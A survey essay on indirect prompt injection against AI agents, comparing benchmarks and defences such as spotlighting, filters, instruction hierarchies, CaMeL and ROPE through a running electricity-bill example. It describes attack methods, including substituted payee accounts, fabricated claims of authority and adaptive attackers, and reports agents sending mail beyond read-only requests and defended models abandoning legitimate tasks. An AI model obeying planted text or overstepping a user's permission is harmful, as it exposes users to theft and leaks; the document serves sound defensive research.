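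Harder tests provide less of this control. On AgentDyn, an undefended agent built on GPT-4o completed all the two-step tasks under attack, but only 23.6% of those with more than ten steps. An agent that fails before it reaches the planted text will look secure. Ma and colleagues had this problem with AgentDojo's office suite and left it out, because their agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases.

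Simple tests also make results comparable. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* ran every model on the same four suites with the same checks, which would have been impossible if each research group had written its own tasks. Even Li and colleagues accept that it made sense to put security first when early agents were so easy to hijack.

These are good reasons to keep using simple tests to check whether a given attack gets through. They are much weaker reasons to trust the utility scores from the same tests, because a defence can score well without ever being tested on an honest instruction. Reporting results separately for each degree of openness, as Ma and colleagues do, keeps most of the experimental control and shows differences that a combined score would hide.

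### Adding attacks to ordinary agent benchmarks

Security tests also go out of date quickly. Terminal-Bench, an ordinary benchmark of how well agents work at a command line, moved to version 3.0 in July 2026 and to 4.0 in August, while the security benchmark AgentDojo still has its original 97 user tasks. To keep security tests current, *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes automatically adding attacks to benchmarks that only measure whether agents get their work done.

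Their system first runs an agent without an attack and records everything it does. A language model then identifies the state-changing actions that the task required, traces which pieces of text informed them, and works out who controls each piece. It chooses where to plant text, a goal for the attacker and a rule for scoring it. The system then searches for wording that works and runs the task again in the original environment. The team started with 150 tasks from Terminal-Bench, AppWorld (personal assistants) and VitaBench (customer service), and ended up with 183 attacks on 107 of them, at 32 to 39 cents per attack.

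Their most useful idea is to define an attack by the source's role in the task. A bystander is someone whose text the agent happens to come across, and any harmful goal they have counts as an attack. A participant is someone whose information the task relies on, and their goal counts only if it goes beyond what they are entitled to claim or decide. A job applicant may describe their own skills but may not instruct the agent to hire them. A company may change the amount on its own bill, but the sender of an unrelated email may not. This definition lets outside text influence the agent legitimately, which the older tests mostly did not allow.

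Under this rule, a company that inflates its own bill is not carrying out an injection, even though the customer loses money. The rule makes sense for measuring whether someone has hijacked the agent, but it cannot show whether a payment was right. It also requires knowing who controls a text, which the benchmark's builders can look up but an agent usually cannot. A language model applies the rule and counts doubtful cases as attacks.

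With no defence, an agent built on DeepSeek's v4-flash model followed the attacker in 44% to 50% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Wang, Xiang and colleagues count an attack as successful once the agent requests the harmful call, even if the call doesn't go through. On AppWorld, attacks that altered an action the task already needed, for example by changing the amount of a payment request, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. Tests that plant only unrelated commands may therefore miss the more dangerous attacks.

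None of the eight defences tested combined strong security with strong utility. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, cut attack success on AppWorld from 50% to 25% and barely reduced utility. CaMeL, which writes the agent's program from the user's request alone, cut attack success to zero, but utility without an attack fell from 82.5% to 33.7%. The zero attack success is partly an artefact, because the planted text was hard to deliver to CaMeL in the test.

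The borrowed tasks still need an outcome that the original benchmark can score. A request to manage a school calendar would be hard to include because two parents might reasonably want an agent to handle the same email differently.

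## First view: take instructions only from the user

Most of the defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed start from the principle that only the user can tell an agent what to do, within limits the developer has set. Emails, files, web pages and tool results count as data, so the agent may read, search and summarise them but should not obey commands inside them.

### The case for going by source

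A request to transfer fifty dollars is ordinary if the user types it, but may be attempted theft if it appears in a web page. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that an agent can't tell from an instruction's wording whether to obey it. The agent can often tell from the source, because an attacker can use any wording but normally can't write in the user's place. A rule about sources therefore doesn't require the agent to recognise malice, and cleverer wording doesn't weaken it.

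Older software offers a precedent. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, where a program can do anything to the machine. Operating systems dealt with this through levels of privilege. Like the parameterised queries that protect databases, these don't depend on judging whether a particular stranger means harm.

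The principle also fits ordinary ideas about consent, since a user who has never opened an email can hardly have agreed to the instructions in it. It covers honest mistakes too, such as the "accidental" injections Hines and colleagues describe, in which a model acts on text written for a human reader. A search for malicious text would miss these because nobody involved is malicious.

Under this view, the user can still lend authority to someone else. If the user writes "follow the instructions in John's email", the agent can follow them because the authority still comes from the user. Proponents disagree about how much outside text may contribute. Some let it supply details such as an amount, but not determine which actions the agent takes, while others restrict the details too. The agent could pay the electricity bill under the first rule but not under the second.

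### Marking and filtering outside text

The lightest defences change only the text the agent reads. Spotlighting, from Hines and colleagues, alters outside text so the model can recognise it, and the model has standing instructions never to obey text altered this way. They tried three alterations. Delimiting puts a marker at each end of a document. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding rewrites the document in a scheme such as base64, which a strong model can read but which looks nothing like a user's request.

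They tested these on 1,000 documents containing planted commands to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse at ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, so they recommend encoding only for stronger models.

Those models date from 2023, and the explanation for the effect is in doubt. Hines and colleagues think the marks work by showing the model where text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes most of the effect to the marks breaking up the tokens of trigger phrases, which makes the model less likely to read them as commands. If that is right, spotlighting depends on the attacker's wording after all.

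A filter removes or rejects suspicious text before the agent sees it. PIGuard is a small classifier that labels text as harmless or as an injection. Li and Liu (2024), who introduced it as *InjecGuard*, found that existing classifiers had learned to treat words like "ignore" as signs of an attack, so they would flag a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. On 339 harmless sentences containing such words, the open-source classifiers got fewer than 60% right, when guessing would get 50%.

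To reduce this bias, Li and Liu ran their trained classifier on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then added 1,000 harmless texts built from the flagged tokens to the training data. The resulting classifier is less biased against harmless words, but it still judges a text without access to the user's request.

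Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, state the principle without qualification: "Instructions in the data should never be followed." Their filter is a language model that reads the user's request alongside the outside text and returns the text with injections removed. They trained it, however, to delete only commands extraneous to the task, because deleting every command would also remove the contents of a harmless to-do list. Averaged over several tests, the filter cut attack success from over 40% to about 2% and lowered utility by about one percentage point.

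Even a 2% success rate per email is a serious risk across an inbox. If an attacker sent 100 emails and each had an independent 2% chance, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that catches one message will probably catch its copies. But an attacker can vary the messages and keep what works. AutoDojo, by Ma and colleagues, automated that process and raised attack success against PIGuard from zero to 28% with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini.

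### Training the model to rank its instructions

Developers can also train the model to follow the ranking. In Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy, the developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's messages, then the output of tools. A lower-ranked instruction is *aligned* if it shares the goals of the higher-ranked ones, and *misaligned* if it opposes or is irrelevant to them.

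To teach the model to follow aligned instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. Under their definition, a web page can contain aligned instructions, such as a link inviting the reader to click for a basketball score, but in that first version they trained the model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing.

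OpenAI's later work states the ranking as a formal rule. In Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, the order is system, developer, user, tool. Let *B₀* be the set of all possible responses and *C_i* the set of responses that the *i*-th role's instructions allow. Going down the ranks,

*B_i* = *B_{i−1}* ∩ *C_i* if some response remains, and otherwise *B_i* = *B_{i−1}*.

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only when it does not conflict with any higher-ranked one. Training GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts raised its average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

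The rule settles conflicts between instructions, but a forged electricity bill need not conflict with the user's request. If the user asks the model to pay the latest bill, sending money to the thief's account looks like one way of doing that, so under the rule the model should comply. An added "service charge" gets through in the same way unless the user has ruled out extra payments. The ranks are also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn a fixed set of fewer than five ranks, so the electricity company and a stranger's advertisement both end up on the lowest one.

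*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on cases where the user's instruction and the planted one clearly compete. Earlier training took an input *x* containing an injection and raised the probability of *y_w*, the response to the user's instruction, by minimising −log *p*(*y_w* | *x*). Chen and colleagues argue that this never shows the model what to avoid, so they add *y_l*, the response to the injection, and train the model to prefer *y_w* to *y_l*. After this training, none of the simpler attacks they tried succeeded, and attacks refined by automated search mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time.

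They can build these pairs without human labelling, because the right response is always the one that follows the user's instruction. This works well when the user asks for a summary. But when the user asks the agent to do what an email says, obeying the email is part of obeying the user, and it is no longer obvious which response to mark as wrong.

### Fixing the permitted actions in advance

A trained tendency can fail, so other defences work outside the model and limit its actions. The simplest is Tool Filter, which, according to Li and colleagues, gives the agent only the tools relevant to the user's task. An agent summarising a document would have no payment tool to misuse. Task Shield instead checks every tool call against the user's stated goal. Ma and colleagues point out that this relies on the user having stated one.

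*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls the arguments of a call as well as the choice of tool. A language model turns the user's request into a list of rules. One rule might allow Slack messages only to the user's own account, and another might allow the agent to read only the 20 most recent emails. Ordinary software then checks each call against the rules, without using the language model, and blocks any call that matches none of them.

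In *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a planner reads the user's request before the agent accesses anything external. It writes the shortest sequence of tool calls needed for the task and a checklist of what each call should contain. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist exposes a planted change of destination, even though the agent would book either flight with the same tool. This check works because the user named the cities. For the electricity bill, the checklist could presumably say only that the payee should come from the bill.

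### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates instructions from data most thoroughly. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works before adding a layer of their own. Applied to the electricity bill, the process would go roughly like this:

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request, but no emails or files, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

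```
emails = search_inbox("electricity bill")
bill = open_newest_attachment(emails)
payee, amount = extract(bill, "account number and amount due")
send_money(payee, amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
3. At the third line, the interpreter hands the bill to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. This model returns the account number and the amount in a fixed format. A command hidden in the bill could make it return the wrong values, but the command never reaches the privileged model.
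4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that inspects the call and the labels on its arguments and then allows or denies the call.

The first three steps protect the plan, because no outside text can add a line to a program that already exists. They don't protect the values the program uses, so an attacker who can't add a payment might still redirect one that is already there. The labels and policies are meant to handle this.

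Labels are useful only if they survive processing. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a case in which the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address still carries the untrusted label when it reaches the policy check, although it now looks like any other address. Nikolaou and colleagues rank the origins in their system from most to least trusted: text written into the program itself, the user's words, outside content, and output from the quarantined model. A value computed from several others takes the worst rank among them:

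*prov*(*f*(*x₁*, …, *x_n*)) = max(*prov*(*x₁*), …, *prov*(*x_n*))

One of their sample policies forbids the agent from sending money if outside content has influenced the recipient or the amount. The program above breaks that policy even if the bill is legitimate, because it takes both values from the bill.

### ROPE and the origin of each value

CaMeL leaves open which origins a policy should accept. ROPE gives a specific answer, which is that a value in a sensitive position must trace back to the user. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, accept three kinds of origin, which they call trust anchors:

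- **T1:** the user's request, and identity details that the platform holds, such as the user's own email address
- **T2:** content from a source that the user named, if the platform can verify the source, as with an email from an authenticated sender
- **T3:** the user's own records, such as past orders or payments, but not text that other people wrote into them

Before deployment, someone lists every tool that changes something and every detail that could cause harm if its value were wrong, and gives each detail a default rule. When a request arrives, a language model called the router reads the request and trusted facts about the account, then adjusts the rules. If the request names Alice as a source, for example, the router may let an address come from Alice's verified emails. The router never reads outside content, so an injection cannot influence it.

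While the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of each text it reads and checks each sensitive value. For a rule *m* that accepts the anchors *A*(*m*), the admissible values at step *t* are

Adm_*t*(*m*) = { *v* : *v* occurs whole in some text *c* ∈ *C_t*(*a*), with *a* ∈ *A*(*m*) },

where *C_t*(*a*) is the set of texts so far that belong to anchor *a*. The agent may change its plan freely, as long as the sensitive values pass. "Whole" prevents a match with part of a longer name or number.

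In one attack-free test, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it, adding that the bill contained the payment instructions. The agent found the bill and tried to pay the account printed on it. ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, a single block of text that anyone might have altered. ROPE blocked a call in 96 of the attack-free runs that failed, and in 83 of those, as in this test, the legitimate value came only from content that an attacker could have written.

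Small changes to the request or the setting could allow the payment. If the user named the company and the account number was in the body of an email from the company's verified address, the number would count as T2. If the user had paid the company before, the number could come from the payment history, under T3. Neither applies to a new supplier's first bill when it arrives as an unsigned file.

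### The electricity bill under three defences

The table compares what a filter, a tool allowlist and CaMeL would do with the request "pay my latest electricity bill". The entries follow from the designs and are not test results. The allowlist permits searching the inbox, opening files and sending money. CaMeL appears twice because its result depends on the policy.

| What the bill contains | Filter | Tool allowlist | CaMeL, payee may come from the bill | CaMeL, payee must come from the user |
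|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest details | Agent pays, unless the filter mistakes the payment line for an attack | Agent pays | Agent pays | Refuses to pay |
| An added command to forward the inbox | Probably removes the command | Blocks the forwarding | Program has no such step | Program has no such step; refuses to pay |
| An added request for a second payment | May remove the request | Lets both payments through | Makes one payment, perhaps to the wrong account | Refuses to pay |
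| A thief's account number in place of the true one | Finds no command to remove; agent pays the thief | Agent pays the thief | Agent pays the thief | Refuses to pay |

All three defences help against the command to forward the inbox, which resembles the attacks in the older tests. The second payment gets past the allowlist. CaMeL's program contains only one payment, but the added request could still mislead the quarantined model about which account number to extract.

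Neither the filter nor the allowlist blocks the substituted account number. CaMeL gives the false number the same label as the true one, so a policy based on labels alone must either accept both, which could send money to a thief, or refuse both, which would prevent payment to a new supplier.

### What the holders can guarantee

Tests can show how often marking, filtering and training stop the attacks tried so far, but none of the three guarantees protection. Defences outside the model can provide some guarantees if certain conditions hold.

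Progent guarantees that the set of calls the agent can make never grows without approval. This holds even if an injection manipulates the model that proposes rule changes, because separate software compares the old rules with the new. The initial rules must still be correct, and the approver must not be deceived.

CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add steps to the program. How well it protects values depends on the quality of the labels and policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three further gaps: CaMeL trusts the initial prompt, an attacker may manipulate what the agent tells the user, and information may leak through side channels such as the time an operation takes. The first gap matters when users paste a stranger's text into a request.

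Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove that, under ROPE, any value the agent uses in a guarded position occurs in the request, the user's identity details, content from a source the user named, or the user's own records. The proof assumes that the platform's statements about origin are true, that the trusted records contain only values of trusted origin, and that the list of sensitive tools and details is complete. They also prove that rewording an injection never changes ROPE's decision about a given value, although it can change what the agent attempts.

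No filter can offer guarantees like these, but they still don't prevent a good deal of harm. Across all the tests with fixed attack texts, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply, which involves no tool call. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient the user had chosen. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive detail entirely to outside text. None of the 51 broke the guarantee, because it covers only where a guarded value came from.

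### The reply to the charge of rigidity

Critics object that a plan or permissions fixed at the start cannot handle steps discovered only during the work. Supporters of this view first reply that the rules can change as long as something controls how they change.

In Progent's main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack, so a language model proposes new rules that allow reading mail and posting messages. A change takes effect at once if the new rules allow only calls that the old rules already allowed. This change widens the agent's powers, so it waits for approval. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, a second change limits messages to that account, which needs no approval. If an injection in a later email then leads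 the language model to propose allowing a tool for sending mail, that change also needs approval, and the approver can reject it.

Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. This is encouraging, but the figure may be much higher for people who delegate whole to-do lists, because an agent can predict the steps of nearly all AgentDojo tasks from the request. Progent can also approve every widening of the rules automatically, which spares the user the questions but removes most of the protection.

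DRIFT sorts unplanned steps by risk. It allows steps that only read something. If a step would change data or involve a third party, a language model judges whether it fits what the user wanted, and DRIFT asks the user about any step that doesn't. (The published tests had no user to ask, so these steps failed.) Another component masks commands in tool results when they conflict with the user's request, partly so that the judging model doesn't see them.

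Ma, Xiao and colleagues object that such a judge may be deceived, because it has to read material that an attacker may have written. They propose taking exceptions only from the user's request. The router can relax a rule when the user names a source, but nothing the agent reads later can relax it further.

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, can allow exceptions. Before any tool runs, it checks the whole program against rules about the order of events. If the program breaks a rule, the privileged model receives an example of the violation and tries to repair the program. One of their rules, from corporate security, forbids the agent to disconnect a computer whose name came from the quarantined model until it has called a tool to confirm the name. A similar rule for payments would forbid paying an account read from a bill until the user had confirmed the number. The repaired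 program would then contain a question to the user, and the agent could pay a legitimate bill.

The reply works better for missing steps than for missing values. A user can sensibly decide whether an agent may post to Slack, but a user asked to confirm an unfamiliar account number may have only the bill to compare it with.

### Training that leaves room for guidance

Some researchers have relaxed this principle. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to resist injections sometimes abandon legitimate tasks halfway. In one case, a user told the agent to change a password without further help. The original model fetched the verification code through its tools and made the change, but the model with defensive training stopped and asked the user for the code.

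They suspect that the model learns to take facts but not guidance from tool results because training repeatedly pushes it away from following directions there and gives it far less practice in following useful ones. They accept, in defining the problem, that tool results may legitimately contain instructions, such as a website's request to enter a code.

RAISED uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. The copy invents small tool-using tasks, many of which the agent can finish only by acting on something a tool tells it, and then solves them. It also writes injections for some of the tool results, without seeing the user's request. A second copy, the student, then trains on the same tasks, sometimes with the injections and sometimes without. In both cases it learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gave each next token when no injection was present. The training minimises

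Σ_*i* *D*_KL( *q_i* ‖ *p_θ*( · | *h′_i* ) ),

where *q_i* is the teacher's distribution at position *i*, *p_θ* is the student's, *h′_i* is the history with or without the injection, and *D*_KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first. Since the useful guidance is present for both copies, the student has no reason to unlearn it.

On AgentDojo, RAISED cut attack success against Google's Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 1.0%, while utility without an attack fell from 84.5% to 83.5%. A newer version of SecAlign was about as secure but reduced utility to 77.3%. Both results come from attacks that weren't designed to get around the defence, so they don't show how well RAISED would work against an attacker who adapts.

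RAISED keeps the user as the source of authority, but the model must work out which outside instructions serve the request, so RAISED cannot offer the kind of guarantee that CaMeL or ROPE can. It also doesn't solve the problem of the substituted account number. The student learns to act as though the injection were absent, which is possible if an attacker has added a command to a bill, but not if the attacker has overwritten the payee's account number, because the bill no longer contains the true one.

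## Second view: judge each action by its context

RAISED trains a model to follow outside instructions that serve the user's request and to ignore the rest. This requires the model to judge context, and some researchers think such judgements should be central to agent security. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. A search for hidden commands would miss this claim because it isn't a command. The claim may also be true, so an agent that ignores all such claims would refuse some approved refunds, while one that believes them all would pay anyone who claims to have approval.

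On this view, whether an action is proper depends on who asks for it, who receives the result, whose interests it affects, what the request is for, and what authority covers it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) makes the same point with an email asking for details of a company's stock market launch, which may be legitimate from a colleague but a prompt injection from someone else.

### Contextual integrity

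The five questions come from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Nissenbaum introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which earlier theories explained poorly.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. A flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of its social setting. Tenants expect to give a landlord details of their finances, so they lose no privacy by doing so. A friend who passes on details of someone's troubled marriage violates that person's privacy, even though the information was never secret from the friend.

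Each norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may flow. Nissenbaum insists on specifying all five, because changing one can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. For instance, a street camera changes the transmission principle even if it shows only what any passer-by could see, because people on the street can see a passer-by but not the person behind the camera.

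A flow that breaks a norm may still be acceptable if it serves wider moral and political values or the purposes of the setting. Diamantis explains in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that checking for this is the theory's second step.

Researchers had already applied the theory to what an agent may disclose. In *PrivacyFlow* (2026), for example, the agent must describe each planned disclosure in these terms and consider what the recipient could deduce from it before acting. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosures to actions in general, by treating an action as a flow from whoever requests it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. For the electricity bill, the parameters would look like this:

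| Parameter | Question about the action | Honest bill | Forged bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request for payment? | The electricity company | A thief posing as the company |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The company | The thief |
| Subject | Whose interests are at stake? | The user's and the company's | The user's and the company's |
| Information type | What does the request ask for? | One payment of $84.20 | One payment of $84.20 |
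| Transmission principle | What authority covers it? | The user's request to pay the company | None, because the user never agreed to pay the thief |

The agent sees a document presented as coming from the company, but it doesn't see the last column. If the document did come from the company, every other entry would be proper. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think many attacks work this way, by supplying a false value for one parameter that would make the action proper if it were true. An added "service charge" is likewise a false claim about authority.

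### Two emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails to test whether current defences can judge context. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. In the authority version, the clause claims that someone has already authorised the user's assistant to reply, perhaps under a company policy. In the neutral version, it makes an ordinary request or says that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains the stock phrases that injection filters look for.

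They first ran two classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails and measured how well each separated the two versions. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen authority email a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen neutral one, so guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

This shows that these two classifiers miss false claims of authority, but not that every classifier must. A classifier trained on claims of authority might well learn to spot them, since the clause is in the text, but it still couldn't determine which ones were true.

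They then gave the emails to an agent with a tool for sending mail. Under the restrictive request, the user asked only for a summary or something similar, so the agent should never have sent anything. Under the permissive request, the user asked it to reply, so it should nearly always have done so. They compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign-70B, which is the same model after training to resist injections. The table shows how often each sent an email:

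| Model | Read-only request, neutral email | Read-only request, authority email | Permissive request, neutral email | Permissive request, authority email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim of authority added only about four percentage points to Llama's failure rate and three to SecAlign's under the read-only request. Most of the failure remained without the claim, and Llama still sent an email about half the time when the user had asked it only to read. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these models disregard the limits of a request than that false authority deceives them.

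SecAlign did much worse than the model it was built from, which is some evidence against the view that training can teach a model to take instructions only from the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught it to resist certain patterns of text, or assumed a simpler setting than one where the agent is sometimes allowed to act. The researchers' standing instructions may also have encouraged the agent to send emails, because they told it to act directly when it judged an email appropriate, without writing a draft or asking the user. An agent that could ask the user first might have appeared much safer.

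In a separate test, the user asked for a summary and a warning about anything suspicious. The emails contained about 4,300 injections written by people in an earlier public contest. Neither model sent any mail, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. A model can apparently learn to ignore an attack without learning to report it, and a user may want to know that someone is trying to attack them.

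Newer models do better on fixed emails. In a sample of 150 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent mail without permission in under 1% of cases. But when an automated attacker could revise its emails after each failure, mostly by fabricating evidence of the user's consent, it eventually succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. The best of those emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

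### Missing history and leaking authority

An agent can misjudge its authority even when nobody attacks it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user lets the agent handle one kind of request from a particular person, without saying what the permission excludes. That person later asks for something outside the permission, such as a riskier kind of action. In some runs, the agent first handled one to ten permitted requests from the same person.

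Giving the agents this history reduced the share of improper requests they carried out from 29.9% to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. The agents still carried out over 90% of proper requests, so they weren't simply becoming more reluctant.

The history may have taught the agents what the user meant, or it may only have made the last request stand out more from a series of similar ones. Either way, an agent seems most likely to overstep when it is new to a user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker who could shape those early exchanges might teach the agent the wrong limits.

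They also tested whether an agent with permission for one request would act on another without permission. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email made two requests. The user had authorised one, an internal task such as updating a tracker, but not the other, a message to someone outside the organisation, such as confirming a commitment to a supplier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user added that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

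So one sentence from the user removed most of the problem, at least where the user knew which sentence to write. The result also raises a doubt about the labels. Without that sentence, the researchers treated everything the user hadn't mentioned as forbidden, but real users leave much of what they want unsaid, and some might have welcomed the message to the supplier. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that in their tests they assume a correct answer where reasonable people may disagree.

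### The impossibility argument

The title of their paper rests on an argument that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. Applied to a first bill from a new electricity supplier, it runs as follows:

1. Whether the agent should pay depends on a claim, namely that the account on the bill belongs to the supplier.
2. A thief can make the same claim falsely.
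3. The agent has no evidence that separates the true claim from the false one.
4. It must therefore treat both bills alike. If it pays, it sometimes pays a thief, and if it refuses, it sometimes turns away an honest supplier.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that an attacker can influence the agent's judgement of what is reasonable without changing the facts. For example, an email might press the agent for a quick confirmation by saying that an important client is about to leave. Replying helps the user if the claim is true, but an attacker could make the same appeal with an invented claim.

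They also prove a version of the argument. Let *w⁺* be a state of the world in which an action *a* is appropriate, and *w⁻* one in which an attacker has made it look appropriate. Suppose the agent observes exactly the same thing, *o*, in both, after all the checks it is able to make. Its policy then gives the action a single probability, *p* = π(*o*, *a*). It wrongly acts in *w⁻* with probability *p* and wrongly holds back in *w⁺* with probability 1 − *p*, and

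*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. If the policy isn't random, one of them is certain.

The algebra is correct, so the open question is whether such pairs of states exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem assumes a pair and doesn't prove that every deployment has one. They also concede that verification can remove the ambiguity. If the supplier signs its bills and the agent can check the signature, the agent can tell the honest bill from the forged one, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Asking the user can also remove the ambiguity if the user knows the answer.

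They reply that each check covers only some claims, while an attacker can invent endless new contexts. This seems right for replies to emails, where almost any story might make an answer appropriate. It is less convincing for payments, because every story a thief tells must lead to an account the thief controls. A reliable check that an account belongs to the company named on the bill would defeat every story in which a thief poses as that company, though it wouldn't help against a real company that overcharges.

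The theorem also gives the two errors equal weight and doesn't account for how common each situation is. Suppose one in 1,000 first bills is forged (an invented figure). For every 1,000 bills, an agent that pays them all makes one mistake, and an agent that refuses them all makes 999. Many people would choose the first agent for an $84.20 bill, but probably not for a deposit on a house. Always paying would also attract more forgeries. So some policies can still be much better than others, even if the theorem holds.

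A human clerk with the same documents would face the same choice, so this weakness isn't specific to judging by context. The same choice arises in ROPE, which sets *p* to zero for an unsigned bill from a new supplier. That protects the user from the thief but hurts the honest supplier.

### Whose norms?

Verification can settle facts, but not what the norms are. Nissenbaum accepts that norms may be implicit, vary between cultures and change over time, and that people often dispute their purposes. Diamantis cites several critics who think different people would reach different conclusions even if they applied the theory carefully to the same facts. His own objection is that this vagueness would favour whichever side can argue better, which in court is usually the company, not the individual.

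He is writing about judges and privacy law, but the worry applies fairly well to agents too. The attacker may have the most practice at arguing, since they can write as many emails as they need. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told their automated attacker to use only persuasion, it succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2, but rarely against Claude Sonnet 4.6. They treat the figure as tentative because the attacker sometimes broke the rule by falsely claiming that the user had consented.

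*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that judging an action by its context is also harder when one request takes an agent through several settings at once. Paying a medical bill from a joint account involves the norms of a clinic, a bank and a household, and it may be hard to say in advance which should apply.

### A formal definition of a secure action

Siu and colleagues try to make the idea precise without relying on social norms. They define the context of an action at step *t* as

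*C_t* = (*p*, *Tr_{t−1}*, *M_t*, *E_t*, *S_{auth,t}*, *G*),

which contains the user's prompt, the record of earlier steps, the stored memory, the state of the outside systems, the sources that are currently authenticated, and a graph of which sources may access which others. An action is secure in that context if it has four properties:

- **Task alignment:** the agent may pursue the user's objective, and the steps so far serve it.
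- **Action alignment:** the next action serves that objective, which they write as *H_a* = 1.
- **Source authorisation:** every source whose instructions led to the action is authenticated, or else *H_a* = 1.
- **Data isolation:** information passes only from sources to destinations that the graph allows.

Data isolation covers failures that most tests can't detect, such as an agent learning a password during one job and using it days later in another. A test that clears the agent's memory between tasks would miss this.

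The "or" in the third property makes that property redundant given the second. Siu and colleagues included it so that a user could tell an agent to follow a recipe from an unauthenticated website. But action alignment already requires *H_a* = 1, so any action that has the second property also has the third, and the source of the instruction doesn't affect the result.

In one of their own examples, a user asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, and the recipe page includes an instruction about which of the user's stored payment methods to use. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the payment method, even though the purchase serves the task, but their formula classifies it as secure.

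A fix would have to give a source authority over some details but not others, so that a recipe could set the oven temperature but not choose the payment card. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) draws this distinction, noting that a record may authorise the choice of a tool without authorising every value the agent passes to it.

Most of the same group took a different approach a few months later. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an indirect injection as any case in which the agent obeys a command from an unauthorised source, whether or not the action serves the task. This definition covers the payment method. But whether a genuine electricity bill counts as an injection then depends on whether "pay this account" is a command or information, and the sentence can be read either way.

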